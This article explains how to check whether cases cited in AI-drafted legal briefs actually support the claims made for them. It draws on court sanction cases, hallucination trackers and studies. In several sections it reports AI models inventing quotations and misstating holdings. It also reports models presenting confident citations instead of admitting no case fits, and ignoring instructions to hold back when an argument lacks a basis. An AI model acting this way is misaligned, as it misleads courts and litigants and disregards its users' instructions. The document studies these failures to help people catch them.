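# Checking whether a cited case supports the claim made for it in AI-drafted legal arguments

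## What a citation to a case asserts, and how a real one can fail

In a legal citation, a writer refers to a source of law, such as a statute or a court's decision, to support a statement. Lawyers call the source an authority and the statement a proposition. A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court must follow or may consider. A citation is faithful if the cited text, read in context, supports the proposition as worded.

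Many lawyers and people who represent themselves now draft arguments with AI language models, and some of those drafts cite cases that do not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court matters in which a party relied on AI-invented material. It had 2,184 entries by October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Fabricated citations get most of the attention, but drafts contain other errors too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which a judge fined two lawyers over decisions that ChatGPT had made up, Charlotin counts ten fabrications, seven misrepresentations of case law and one false quotation. An unsupported citation is a citation to a real case that does not support the proposition it is cited for. It is harder to notice than a fabricated one because every name and number in it may be correct.

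### Which decisions a court must follow

The United States is a common-law country, which means its courts settle new disputes partly by following what courts decided in earlier ones. This practice is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". Its aim is consistent and predictable outcomes, according to *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide from Georgetown University's law school. Other common-law countries also cite precedent, but they rank their courts and write their citations differently, so the American rules do not apply there unchanged.

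A court must follow binding authority, which comes from a higher court whose territory includes it. Any other decision is persuasive authority, which counts only as far as its reasoning convinces the court. In the federal system, 94 district courts hold trials, 12 regional courts of appeals (the "circuits") review them, and the Supreme Court is above them all. A federal district court in North Carolina must therefore follow the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court, but it may disregard a Ninth Circuit decision, however relevant. District court decisions bind no other court. Three judges normally decide a case in a court of appeals, but in rare cases the full court sits (*en banc*), and its decision binds later three-judge panels. Courts also follow their own past decisions unless they have a good reason, beyond disagreement, to depart from them.

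Each state has its own hierarchy of courts. Federal district and circuit decisions do not bind state courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court decides questions of federal law for both state and federal courts. Wayne and colleagues warn that court names can mislead, since Virginia's Court of Appeals is an intermediate court while New York's is the highest in the state.

### The parts of a citation

In a paper on whether language models can detect unsupported citations, Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, takes apart an ordinary one, to the case of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*. After the case name and a comma, the citation runs:

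217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

The case name identifies the parties. F.R.D. stands for *Federal Rules Decisions*, the reporter, or published series, in which the opinion appears. The opinion begins on page 309 of volume 217. Page 322 is the pinpoint page, or pincite, which the writer relies on to support the proposition. The parenthesis gives the year and the court, which is the federal district court for the Southern District of New York. Because the decision comes from a district court, no other court has to follow it.

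Public Resource's *The Indigo Book* (2023), a free citation manual, explains case citations by describing a shelf of bound volumes, each with the reporter's name and volume number on its spine. Few researchers use the books now, but the numbers still locate the case. When a reporter publishes only one court's decisions, the writer omits the court's name, so a citation to "429 U.S. 97" can only be to a Supreme Court decision. If a higher court later affirmed or reversed the decision, the writer notes that at the end of the citation.

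A citation may also include a signal, a word or phrase before the case name that marks how the authority relates to the proposition. *Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026), a guide to the standard American citation manual, illustrates signals with *Estelle v. Gamble*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision on medical care in prisons. A writer who uses no signal claims that the case directly supports the proposition. *Estelle* can be cited this way for the statement that prison officers may not be deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. For the statement that proper medical care for prisoners is important, the writer needs *see*, because the Court never said so explicitly and the reader has to make a short inference. *See* is also the right signal when the proposition concerns the writer's own client, because the cited case did not involve that client.

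*Cf.* marks an analogy. Miller's example is the proposition that a broken leg is a serious medical need, followed by *cf.* and a case in which the court held that a broken arm was one. Without the *cf.*, the citation would be false, even with the same case, page and proposition. *Contra* introduces an authority that directly contradicts the proposition, and *but see* introduces one that clearly weighs against it. *See generally* points to background and is the only signal that doesn't require a pinpoint page. Anyone checking a citation therefore has to read the signal as part of the claim. Verma ran an automated classifier over court opinions and briefs, and it labeled 69 to 70 percent of citations as direct support for a legal rule. It labeled the rest as procedural history, background, comparison or contrary authority.

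### Holding and dictum

Even a binding court does not bind with every sentence it writes. Its holding is what it decided on a point of law that was necessary to its result. A remark that the result did not need is a dictum (plural *dicta*), which later courts may respect or ignore. Suppose a state's highest court wrote this, in an invented case called *Orrin v. Pell*:

> The light on a shared stairway failed, and the tenant wrote to her landlord about it twice. Three weeks later, with the stairway still dark, she fell and broke her wrist. A landlord who has written notice of a hazard in a shared area and leaves it unfixed for three weeks must pay for the injury it causes, so we uphold the award. Notice by telephone would probably also be enough.

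*Orrin* supports the proposition that a landlord who ignores, for three weeks, written notice that a shared stairway is dark must pay the tenant who falls there, because the court held this on the facts before it.

*Orrin* only partly supports the proposition that a landlord must pay for injuries from a hazard in a shared area once a tenant has reported it in writing or by telephone. The support for telephone reports is a dictum, which the court qualified with "probably". The proposition also omits that the landlord in *Orrin* had the tenant's letter for three weeks. A landlord who had the letter for a single afternoon would have a decent argument that *Orrin* does not apply to him.

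The landlord in this case had received two letters about the hazard, so the court did not need to consider a landlord who had received no report. The case therefore does not support the claim that a landlord must pay for injuries in shared areas whether or not anyone reported the hazard. A hurried reader could easily miss the error because the claim and the opinion both involve a landlord, a hazard and an injury.

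The line between holding and dictum is less clear in real opinions. The *Orrin* court spoke of "a hazard", but the case involved only a failed light, so a later court might treat the broader word as more than the case required. The Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a court upholds a traffic stop because of several suspicious facts together, then adds that a bad neighborhood alone would have been enough. Most courts would call the addition dictum.

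Necessity also works poorly as a test when a court rests its result on two independent grounds. Neither ground was strictly necessary, since the other would have been enough, but courts generally treat both as holdings. Abramowicz and Stearns, in *Defining Dicta*, avoid this problem by leaving necessity out of their definition. They define a holding as a proposition that the court actually decided, that rests on the facts of the case, and that is on a path of reasoning leading to the judgment, and they treat everything else as dicta.

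Judges sometimes disagree about whether a particular sentence in an opinion is a holding or dictum, even when a great deal is at stake. Brenda Andrew, sentenced to death by an Oklahoma jury for murdering her husband, argued that irrelevant evidence about her sex life had made her trial unfair. Under a 1996 statute, a federal court could help her only if the state court had unreasonably applied the Supreme Court's holdings, as opposed to its dicta, or had unreasonably determined the facts. She relied on a sentence in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), where the Court wrote that the Due Process Clause offers relief when evidence is so prejudicial that it makes a trial fundamentally unfair. The federal appeals court called the sentence a "pronouncement", not a holding, and rejected her claim.

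In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrew v. White* (2025), the majority disagreed. It reasoned that the sentence was indispensable to the decision in *Payne*, which had removed one protection for defendants, a flat ban on evidence about a victim's life and the family's loss, partly because the due process protection remained. The two dissenting justices thought a fair-minded judge could conclude that the sentence was not a holding. The majority also limited its definition of a holding to the 1996 statute, so a brief that cited *Andrew* for what "holding" means in every setting would claim more than the case supports.

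Courts do not always distinguish dictum from holding. Judge Pierre Leval (2006), in *Judging Under the Constitution*, complained that this failure was becoming more common, and argued that a court that accepts an earlier dictum as binding neglects its duty to decide the question itself. A later opinion that repeats a remark as settled law is therefore not good evidence that the earlier court settled it.

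### Four questions and seven faults

Checking a citation to a case involves four separate questions: whether the case exists, whether the name, numbers, court and year identify it correctly, whether it supports the proposition, and whether it is still law. A citation can pass one of these checks and fail another. Verma reproduces a citation to *Zubulake* from a real court filing in which the case exists and the reference is accurate, but the filing credits the court with the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable", which does not appear in the opinion. The idea was consistent with what the court said across its several *Zubulake* rulings, which made the invented quotation more believable.

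Official rules do not always distinguish between citing a case accurately and citing one that supports the claim. Florida's courts now require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer could take "accurately cited" to mean that the case supports the proposition, or only that the name and numbers are right. Lawyers also have professional duties to the court beyond such a rule.

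*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, Princeton, 2026) sorts citation errors from court filings into five types, as the basis for a benchmark of checking software. Its examples are useful because the labels alone make the errors sound more alike than they are.

- **Non-existent citation.** A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case.
- **Mismatched case name.** A lawyer cited a Pennsylvania state decision called *Tinch*, with a number from the commercial database Westlaw. The number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York.
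- **Wrong pinpoint page.** The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the quotation or support the proposition. The court example here is really of a missing page: an Ohio judge warned a lawyer that the court would disregard case citations that lacked one.
- **Misquotation.** A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, for words about courts' power "to police themselves". The quotation was not in it.
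- **Misrepresented content.** A defense lawyer wrote that the Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had emphasized that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of defamatory statements. The case is real, and it contains nothing on the point.

One citation can have several of these faults at once. When Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate citations, they counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so they describe the result as a lower bound. Their measure does not include citations to real cases that fail to support the claim made for them.

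The taxonomy leaves out two faults that matter just as much to a court. The first is citing superseded authority, where the decision says what the writer claims but a later court has overruled it or a legislature has changed the law. In filings from *Tolbert v. State*, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in January 2026, Charlotin records an overturned case alongside false quotations and a misrepresented case. In a Colorado federal case from November 2025, Charlotin records a repealed law alongside four fabricated and four misrepresented cases.

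A citation can also be wrong about the court. Sometimes it names a court that did not decide the case. Perhaps more often, the writer names the right court but misstates the decision's weight. For example, a brief to a federal judge in Ohio might say that the law "requires" something and cite only a Ninth Circuit opinion. The opinion may support the rest of the claim, but it isn't binding in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit.

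Some of these faults show up in a database within seconds, while others stay hidden until someone reads the opinion.

| Fault | Question at issue | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Does it exist? | Looking up the volume, reporter and page |
| Mismatched name | Is it correctly identified? | The same lookup, comparing the two names |
| Wrong court | Is it correctly identified, and does it bind? | A lookup for the court's name; knowledge of court ranks for its weight |
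| Misquotation | Does it support the proposition? | A word search of the opinion, then reading around the match |
| Wrong pinpoint page | Does it support the proposition? | Reading that page, in a copy that shows the reporter's page breaks |
| Misrepresented content | Does it support the proposition? | Reading the opinion |
| Superseded authority | Is it still law? | A citator, then reading the later decision or statute |

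A citator is a service, such as Shepard's or KeyCite, that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how they treated it. Free databases do not provide this. CourtListener, the large nonprofit collection that Liu and colleagues used, has no information on whether a precedent is still good law. Public copies of opinions also sometimes lack the official page numbers, so it can be impossible to check a pinpoint page in them.

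A word search can mislead by finding the quoted words in a dissent, which is printed with the decision but is not part of what the court decided.

An empty lookup does not prove that a citation is fabricated. In the test portion of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues found 132 correct citations for which CourtListener returned nothing because its coverage is incomplete. A successful lookup, in turn, does not prove that the case supports the claim. *Blackwell v. Eskin* would pass because the name, volume, page and court all belong to a real decision. The only error was in the sentence the lawyer wrote before the citation.

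## How AI drafting attaches real cases to claims they do not support

A language model writes a brief in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text so far. It produces both the legal claim and the citation this way, and nothing in the process checks the claim against the court's opinion. After a claim about defamation, the name of a real defamation case is a very likely continuation, whether or not the case supports the claim. The kind of error depends on what the user gave the model and what the user asked for.

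### Writing from memory

A model without a search tool relies on what it learned in training, when it was adjusted to predict text that included opinions, briefs and articles about them. It can reproduce some famous passages, but it has no library of opinions to consult and mostly retains which words appear together. For example, the name *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court case, often appears near discussions of attorney's fees and frivolous claims. When asked to argue about fees, the model writes a rule that sounds like the law of fees, then a case name that often appears near such words, then the volume and page. For a much-cited case, the volume and page tend to be right because they appear in the same form again and again. The model is more likely to get the rule wrong, since the rule appears in many wordings and alongside different facts.

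The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi found errors that look like this in a 2025 reply brief. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact, but no non-existent cases. The brief cited *Edwards v. General Motors* for a rule about how appeals courts review penalties that a judge imposes without notice or a hearing, but *Edwards* mentions neither the lack of notice nor that kind of review. The brief also said that the court in *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty, when that court had affirmed one. It gave two differently worded quotations of the same point from page 836 of *Fox*, and the court listed both as fabricated.

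The court concluded that counsel had used AI to draft much or all of the brief, but it did not establish how the software worked. Two of the six sources that counsel named are AI products for legal research, so some of the errors may have come from a tool with a search function. Elrod remarked that AI errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law attached to real cases, and that these are harder to recognize than fake cases.

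An older experiment, published by Matthew Dahl and colleagues in 2024, tested memory more directly by asking four language models to state a case's main holding given only its citation and year. Liu and colleagues later compared 300 of those answers with the opinions on Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as correct, even though they had tilted the sample toward answers that the original experiment had not marked as hallucinated. Current models would surely do better, but the test isolates errors about what a case held, since all 300 citations were to real cases.

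### Working from retrieved cases

Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software retrieves documents and a model writes an answer from them. The software searches a database of opinions for passages that match the user's question and adds the few closest matches to the model's input. The retrieved cases are therefore real, but a passage can be on the right topic without supporting the claim. An opinion that rejects a rule uses much the same words as one that adopts it, and a passage may come from the court's summary of the losing argument.

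A model can misstate a case even when the research tool has found the right one. In the invented case of *Orrin v. Pell*, the court held a landlord liable because he left a stairway dark for three weeks after written notice, and added that notice by telephone would "probably" be enough. Suppose the tool retrieves *Orrin* for a lawyer whose client phoned her landlord once, the day before she fell. If the model writes that landlords are liable for hazards that tenants report by telephone, it presents a dictum as a holding and omits both the "probably" and the three-week delay.

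The retrieved case can also come from the wrong court. A speaker quoted in the ABA Journal warned that these platforms might supply case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso, or federal law where state law governs. Both cities are in Texas but have different intermediate courts of appeals.

Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In a test that UNC Law Library cites, commercial tools that use retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes a federal matter from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted that legal claims in them came from a Westlaw AI tool and had not been checked.

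### Condensing and polishing

A lawyer may start with a sound draft and ask a model only to shorten it. The model can copy a citation unchanged but rewrite the sentence it supports, cutting qualifications because they make the sentence long. Suppose the draft cites *Orrin* for the sentence "A landlord who leaves a hazard in a shared area unfixed for three weeks after written notice must pay for the injury." The model might shorten this to "Landlords must pay for injuries from hazards that tenants report," which *Orrin* does not support. Dropping a *cf.* to save space causes a similar error, because the writer then claims direct support from a case that offers only an analogy.

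AI drafting can also change the wording of real quotations. To build test material, Liu and colleagues had a model replace one or two words inside real quotations with synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The altered quotation is false even though its meaning is unchanged. Asking a model to improve a paragraph's style can produce the same error. Correcting the quotation is not enough if the claim it supports is also wrong. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks around invented quotations but left the false propositions in place.

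The evidence that polishing has caused errors in real filings is thin. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found the writing assistant Grammarly among the tools named in Charlotin's database and inferred that even proofreading carries some risk. It did not show that proofreading had changed how any filing described a case's holding. In *Fletcher*, counsel told the court that she had used AI only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs, but the court did not believe her, so the case is not a clear example of an error caused by polishing.

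### Supplying a case when none fits

Sometimes no court has said what the writer wants to claim. A good research assistant reports that, but a model will often offer the nearest case it can find or recall. Demir traces this to how developers train and test models, following an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 60 of them. If it leaves the other 40 blank, it scores 60. If it guesses and gets a quarter of them right, it scores 70. Unless the test deducts points for wrong answers, guessing raises the score, so developers who select models for high scores also favor guessing. In a brief, the guess appears as a confident citation to the wrong case.

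Telling a model to hold back does not reliably prevent this. Demir cites a study in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most produced arguments anyway. When Demir removed the correct holding from items in his own multiple-choice test, generative models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of them.

Most users don't give that instruction. One prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote for their drafting experiment concerns a woman who wants to sue without paying court fees. A magistrate judge has recommended refusing her request, and the prompt asks for an objection and tells the model to "Cite relevant cases to support the objection." She argues, among other things, that she shares a bank account with her husband but cannot freely spend the money in it. The prompt asks for cases that support her whether or not any exist. If none supports her on this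 point, the closest match could well be one in which a court counted the husband's money against the wife.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tracked how citation errors changed as models improved. They collected court filings with AI errors and worked backward to 92 prompts that could have produced those filings. They gave the same prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people without lawyers were likely to use it. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw.

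The table gives the share of citations with a non-existent case or a mismatched name, the only two faults they counted.

| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 (the best result) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The increase from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), so a newer model is not automatically safer. The experiment ended with a 2025 model, and it would be rash to assume that the increase continues in the models OpenAI has released since.

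Small error rates add up over a whole brief. If errors were independent, a draft with 20 citations would have about a 22 percent chance of containing at least one error at the best model's rate (1 − (1 − 0.0123)^20), and about a 74 percent chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Errors probably cluster in some drafts, which would lower the share of drafts affected, but newer models also put more citations into each document, which raises it.

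These rates are only a lower bound on unsupported citations, since a model could score zero and still misstate every case it cited. They also may not rise and fall with the rate of unsupported citations, because a developer who stops a model from inventing cases without training it to indicate when it has none may instead get real cases cited for claims they don't support.

The GPT-4o models also cited less prominent cases than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, and its median case had more than 500 later citations. For the GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. Liu and colleagues note that a wider choice of cases may make for better-tailored arguments, but that obscure cases are harder to verify. A judge is much more likely to notice that a brief misstates a famous decision than a case she has never read. Obscure cases are probably also riskier for a model that writes from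 memory, since its training text contains fewer descriptions of what those cases held.

### Naming a case without relying on it

When a lawyer writes "under *Orrin*, the landlord must pay", a reader assumes that the lawyer relied on *Orrin* to reach that conclusion. A writer relies on a case, in this sense, if a different holding would have changed the conclusion. A model can cite the correct case without relying on it, by reaching a conclusion from the facts and then adding the case name that usually goes with that conclusion.

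In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested for this by changing the authority and keeping everything else the same. They told seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to name the authority behind each answer. The models named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers, depending on the model and the task.

For American case law, Sadhu and colleagues gave six of the models 30 questions from CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice set made from court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding blanked out, and the model has to pick the missing holding from five options. The researchers' software detected the cited case's name in 24 of the questions, and they replaced it with "Doe v. Roe". The models then changed their answers on only 0 to 21.7 percent of those questions,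 or about five at most.

The results do not show that the models did not use the case, because the passage around the citation may be enough to identify the right answer. Suppose the passage reads: "The landlord had her letter for a month and did nothing, so he must pay. *See Orrin v. Pell* (holding that ____)." A reader who has never heard of *Orrin* would correctly choose the option about landlords and written notice, even if the name were changed to "Doe v. Roe". The real questions in CaseHOLD are harder because the wrong options resemble the right one in wording, but the six models still got 73 to 83 percent of them right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In separate checks with the case names removed, Demir also found that models have learned much of the case law but do not depend on it to answer. Sadhu and colleagues themselves say that the name may have been redundant.

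The study's other swaps are better evidence. In one, the models read a confidentiality agreement and decided whether it imposed a certain obligation, then answered again about a different obligation. In twelve of the thirty items, the correct answers to the two questions differ, so a model has to change its answer to get both right. The models changed their answers in only 50 to 67 percent of these. Some of the failures may be plain misreadings, and twelve items is a tiny sample. The tested models are also smaller than the ones most lawyers use, and the test involved contract terms rather than precedents. The study gives a reason not to treat a correct case name as proof that the case shaped the argument, but it does not measure how often AI-drafted briefs cite cases that did not shape their arguments.

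A test closer to legal drafting would give a model the full text of an opinion, ask for an argument, and then repeat the request with the holding reversed. If the argument stayed the same, it did not depend on what the cited case held.

### What the public tracker counts

Charlotin's database is the largest collection of errors from real filings. Demir reports that it listed 2,203 court matters in October 2026, and that in 933 of them (42 percent) someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. By 23 November the database listed 2,334 matters, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

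The 933 matters overlap with those involving fake cases. In an early 2026 copy of the database, Charlotin recorded misrepresented case law in 16 matters from 12 to 22 January, and 15 of them also involved a fabricated case. Careless drafting may produce both errors, or a fake case may prompt a judge or an opponent to check the rest of the brief. If the second explanation is right, courts are missing many unsupported citations in briefs where every case is real. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained any hallucinations, but Charlotin's own checking software found at least two, along with several misrepresentations.

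The database has other limits as a measure. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes only matters in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, not mere allegations. In most entries the court inferred the use of AI and nobody named the tool, so a person may have written some of the misstatements. Coverage also depends on access to court records. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that the United States had 1,240 entries in July 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list had reached only 100 by October, even though it includes suspected cases. Robert notes that American court information is easier to get.

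Some writers turn the count into a rate. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the software vendor Clio divides about 40 million American cases by the 955 or so hallucination cases that Charlotin had then found in the United States, and gets one hallucination in 41,000 cases. Clio concedes that the true number is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only errors that someone caught. The 40 million also includes cases in which nobody used AI or nobody filed a brief. A useful rate would require knowing the number of AI-drafted briefs and checking every citation in a random sample of them.

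Even the trend in filings with errors is hard to interpret without knowing how many briefs are drafted with AI, because AI use is growing quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If the number of AI-drafted filings tripled while the share with errors halved, the number with errors would still rise by half.

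The count has fallen recently. Robert gives 462 matters for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. He may be right, but recent quarters are also incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By October 2026 it had 939 from before 2026, so Charlotin had found more than 200 older ones. Similar additions could erase the difference between the first and third quarters. Courts are also slow. In *Fletcher*, the court issued its first order about the brief's errors about three months after the brief, and its decision two months after that. Unsupported citations could also be rising while the total falls, if judges notice fewer of them once the fake cases are gone.

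### Citation errors before AI

Lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had language models, so some of the 933 matters might have contained errors even without AI. We would need the rate of unsupported citations in older briefs to know how much AI adds to the problem.

Liu and colleagues built their test material from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, assuming the citations were sound. When a GPT-5 checker flagged passages that should have been clean, they looked again and found 17 mistakes by the original lawyers. Most were typing errors, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, or volume 587 for volume 567. A few were misquotations, such as "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping".

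These slips are not a baseline for unsupported citations, because the researchers rechecked only passages the software had flagged as a missing case, a wrong name or a misquotation. They did not check whether each opinion cited in the briefs supported its proposition. They also chose appellate briefs because these are among the most careful documents lawyers file, whereas people without lawyers account for most of the American matters in Charlotin's database for 2026.

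A fair comparison of how often briefs misstated cases before and after ChatGPT would mix briefs from before and after 2022 and have lawyers read the cited opinions without knowing which briefs were which. Old court decisions are a poor substitute for such a study. Above the Law argues that before ChatGPT, wrong citations and quotations seldom led a judge to mention the rule on sanctions and almost never led to a penalty. An opponent might point out in reply that a case did not say what the brief claimed, and the judge would give the argument less weight. No one counted these errors, so the few old decisions that mention them don't show how common they were.

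## Confirming the case, the court and the page

A citation identifies a decision by its name, its place in a reporter or number in a database, its court, its date, and sometimes its docket number, which the court assigns when a case begins. In a correct citation, all of these lead to the same decision. Any of them can be wrong in an AI draft, so the checker verifies each one separately. This usually takes a few minutes and very little legal judgment.

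### Looking up the citation

1. Enter the volume, reporter and first page, or the database number, without the case name. The result is the decision that the number really belongs to. A name search is a poor start because it often turns up something similar, which a hurried reader may accept.
2. Compare the decision's name, court, full date and docket number with those in the citation.
3. Open the opinion itself, not a summary, and read the name of the court at the top.
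4. Find the pinpoint page. Many online copies mark where each printed page begins, with an asterisk and the page number in the middle of the text. The page has to fall inside the opinion, so a citation to page 305 of a decision that begins on page 309 must be wrong.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the case is fake.

| What the lookup finds | What it suggests | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
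| The right case, with one digit or letter different | A typing error | Correct it and continue |
| The same parties, but another date | A different ruling in the same case | Find the ruling with the cited date |
| An unrelated case | A wrong number for a real case, or an invented case | Search by name, then by docket number |
| The right case, from another court | A false label, which may change the case's weight | Work out whether the real court binds this one |
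| The right case, but the page lies outside it | A pinpoint that nobody checked | Search the whole opinion for the point |
| Nothing | A gap in the database, a typing error or a fabrication | Search elsewhere |

### The citations in *Bevins*

Patricia Bevins claimed that bacteria in a cleaning product had injured her, and the companies she sued asked a federal judge in Philadelphia to dismiss the case. Her lawyer's briefs cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a March 27, 2019 decision of the Pennsylvania Superior Court, an intermediate appeals court.

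In his *Memorandum Re: Motion to Dismiss and Sanctions* (2025), Judge Baylson describes checking each part of the citation. There is a real case called *Tinch*, but the North Carolina Supreme Court decided it in 1997. The docket number, 1712 EDA 2018, belongs to an irrelevant criminal appeal. The Westlaw number, 2019 WL 1396975, belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in the Northern District of New York decided on March 28, 2019. Baylson also looked for a typing error that could explain the citation and found none.

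The lawyer cited a second case, *Burton v. Danek*, and dated it July 31, 1997. Its Westlaw number led to a postal dispute that another New York federal court had decided on July 22 of that year, and its docket number led to a drug company's case that had ended before July 31.

A check of only the name or only the Westlaw number could have passed *Tinch*, because the name belongs to a real case and the number to a real decision from the right week. The lawyer's dates differ from the real ones by only one day for *Tinch* and nine for *Burton*. Westlaw numbers decisions roughly in the order it adds them, so a model that has seen many such citations could plausibly learn which numbers go with which weeks. A number that fits its date is therefore weak evidence that the case exists.

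The lawyer said that he had meant to cite a case other than *Tinch* and had missed the error because he was proofreading while tired. He blamed the *Burton* error on colleagues who used different search engines. Baylson was unconvinced, because neither explanation accounted for why parts of the same citation led to different cases. He wrote that both citations "appear to be" AI hallucinations made from pieces of real cases. The lawyer never said whether he had used AI, so his use of it remains an inference.

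Ordinary slips look different, and Baylson's own opinion contains one. It cites *Kratz v. American Stores*, a 1948 Pennsylvania decision, to volume 59 of A.3d, the third series of the *Atlantic Reporter*. Publishers number volumes in order, and the opinion cites volume 55 of that series for a 2012 decision, so volume 59 can't contain a case from 1948. Changing A.3d to A.2d corrects the citation.

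The opinion also shows why the full date matters. Baylson cites two 2019 rulings by the same judge in *Zuzel v. SEPTA*, a dispute over a broken walker. He cites the April ruling on defective design and the July ruling on defective manufacturing. A citation with only the name, court and year would fit both.

Sometimes a search for the citation number returns nothing. A brief to the Sixth Circuit cited *Berg v. Knox County*, 2024 WL 2012345, as a March 2024 decision of that court. According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court found no result for the Westlaw number. It then searched Westlaw for any document citing a Sixth Circuit decision of that name and found only the briefs of the party that had cited it. This second search is worth copying because other lawyers and judges tend to cite a real appellate decision sooner or later,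 though the search is less informative for a very recent decision.

### Real cases with the wrong court

An error about which court decided a case matters because the court determines whether a judge has to follow the decision. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation suit in Colorado over claims about an election, a defendant claimed in a brief that the Tenth Circuit had recognized a rule in a 2010 case, *Capital Solutions*. The brief cited the case to F. Supp. 2d, the second series of the *Federal Supplement*, which publishes federal district court decisions, so the reporter was inconsistent with the court named. Judge Nina Wang noted in an order that the decision came from the district court in Kansas and that nobody had appealed it to the Tenth Circuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reproduces her order.

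The lawyer asked the court to overlook the error because, he said, he had not used the case to support an unsupported legal proposition. The court rejected this argument in a later ruling, which appears in *5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*. Another district court's decision did not bind the court, so the false label misrepresented the decision's legal significance. The court called the error "material" in itself and also found that the brief had misstated the holding.

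Nobody established whether AI wrote that citation, but the same lawyers had admitted that AI produced the errors in an earlier brief, though they said they had filed the wrong draft. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado counted nearly thirty defective citations in that brief. The defects included misstatements about whether a case came from a binding court such as the Tenth Circuit, and cases wrongly attributed to the District of Colorado itself.

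In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, an immigration appeal before the Seventh Circuit, about half the cases in the opening brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). The false labels made the cases look like the court's own precedents. The lawyer who filed the brief said another lawyer had used generative AI to write it, and *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) identifies the tool as ChatGPT. If a user asks for Seventh Circuit cases and none fit, a model may attach that label to a case from another court.

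The checker has to read the court's name on the opinion to catch most wrong court labels, because the reporter's name would not expose them. The *Federal Reporter* publishes decisions from all 13 federal courts of appeals, so a Ninth Circuit decision mislabeled as Seventh Circuit still has a normal citation. The *Atlantic Reporter* likewise covers several states, and includes decisions from both Pennsylvania's Supreme Court and its Superior Court.

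Even a decision from the right court may not be binding. Courts of appeals issue many "unpublished" decisions, which they do not treat as precedent. Baylson cites one from the Third Circuit, the court directly above his own, and marks it "non-precedential". A draft that omits that label makes the case look stronger than it is, but the reporter in the citation is still a useful clue. Baylson's case is in F. App'x (the *Federal Appendix*), which printed only unpublished decisions.

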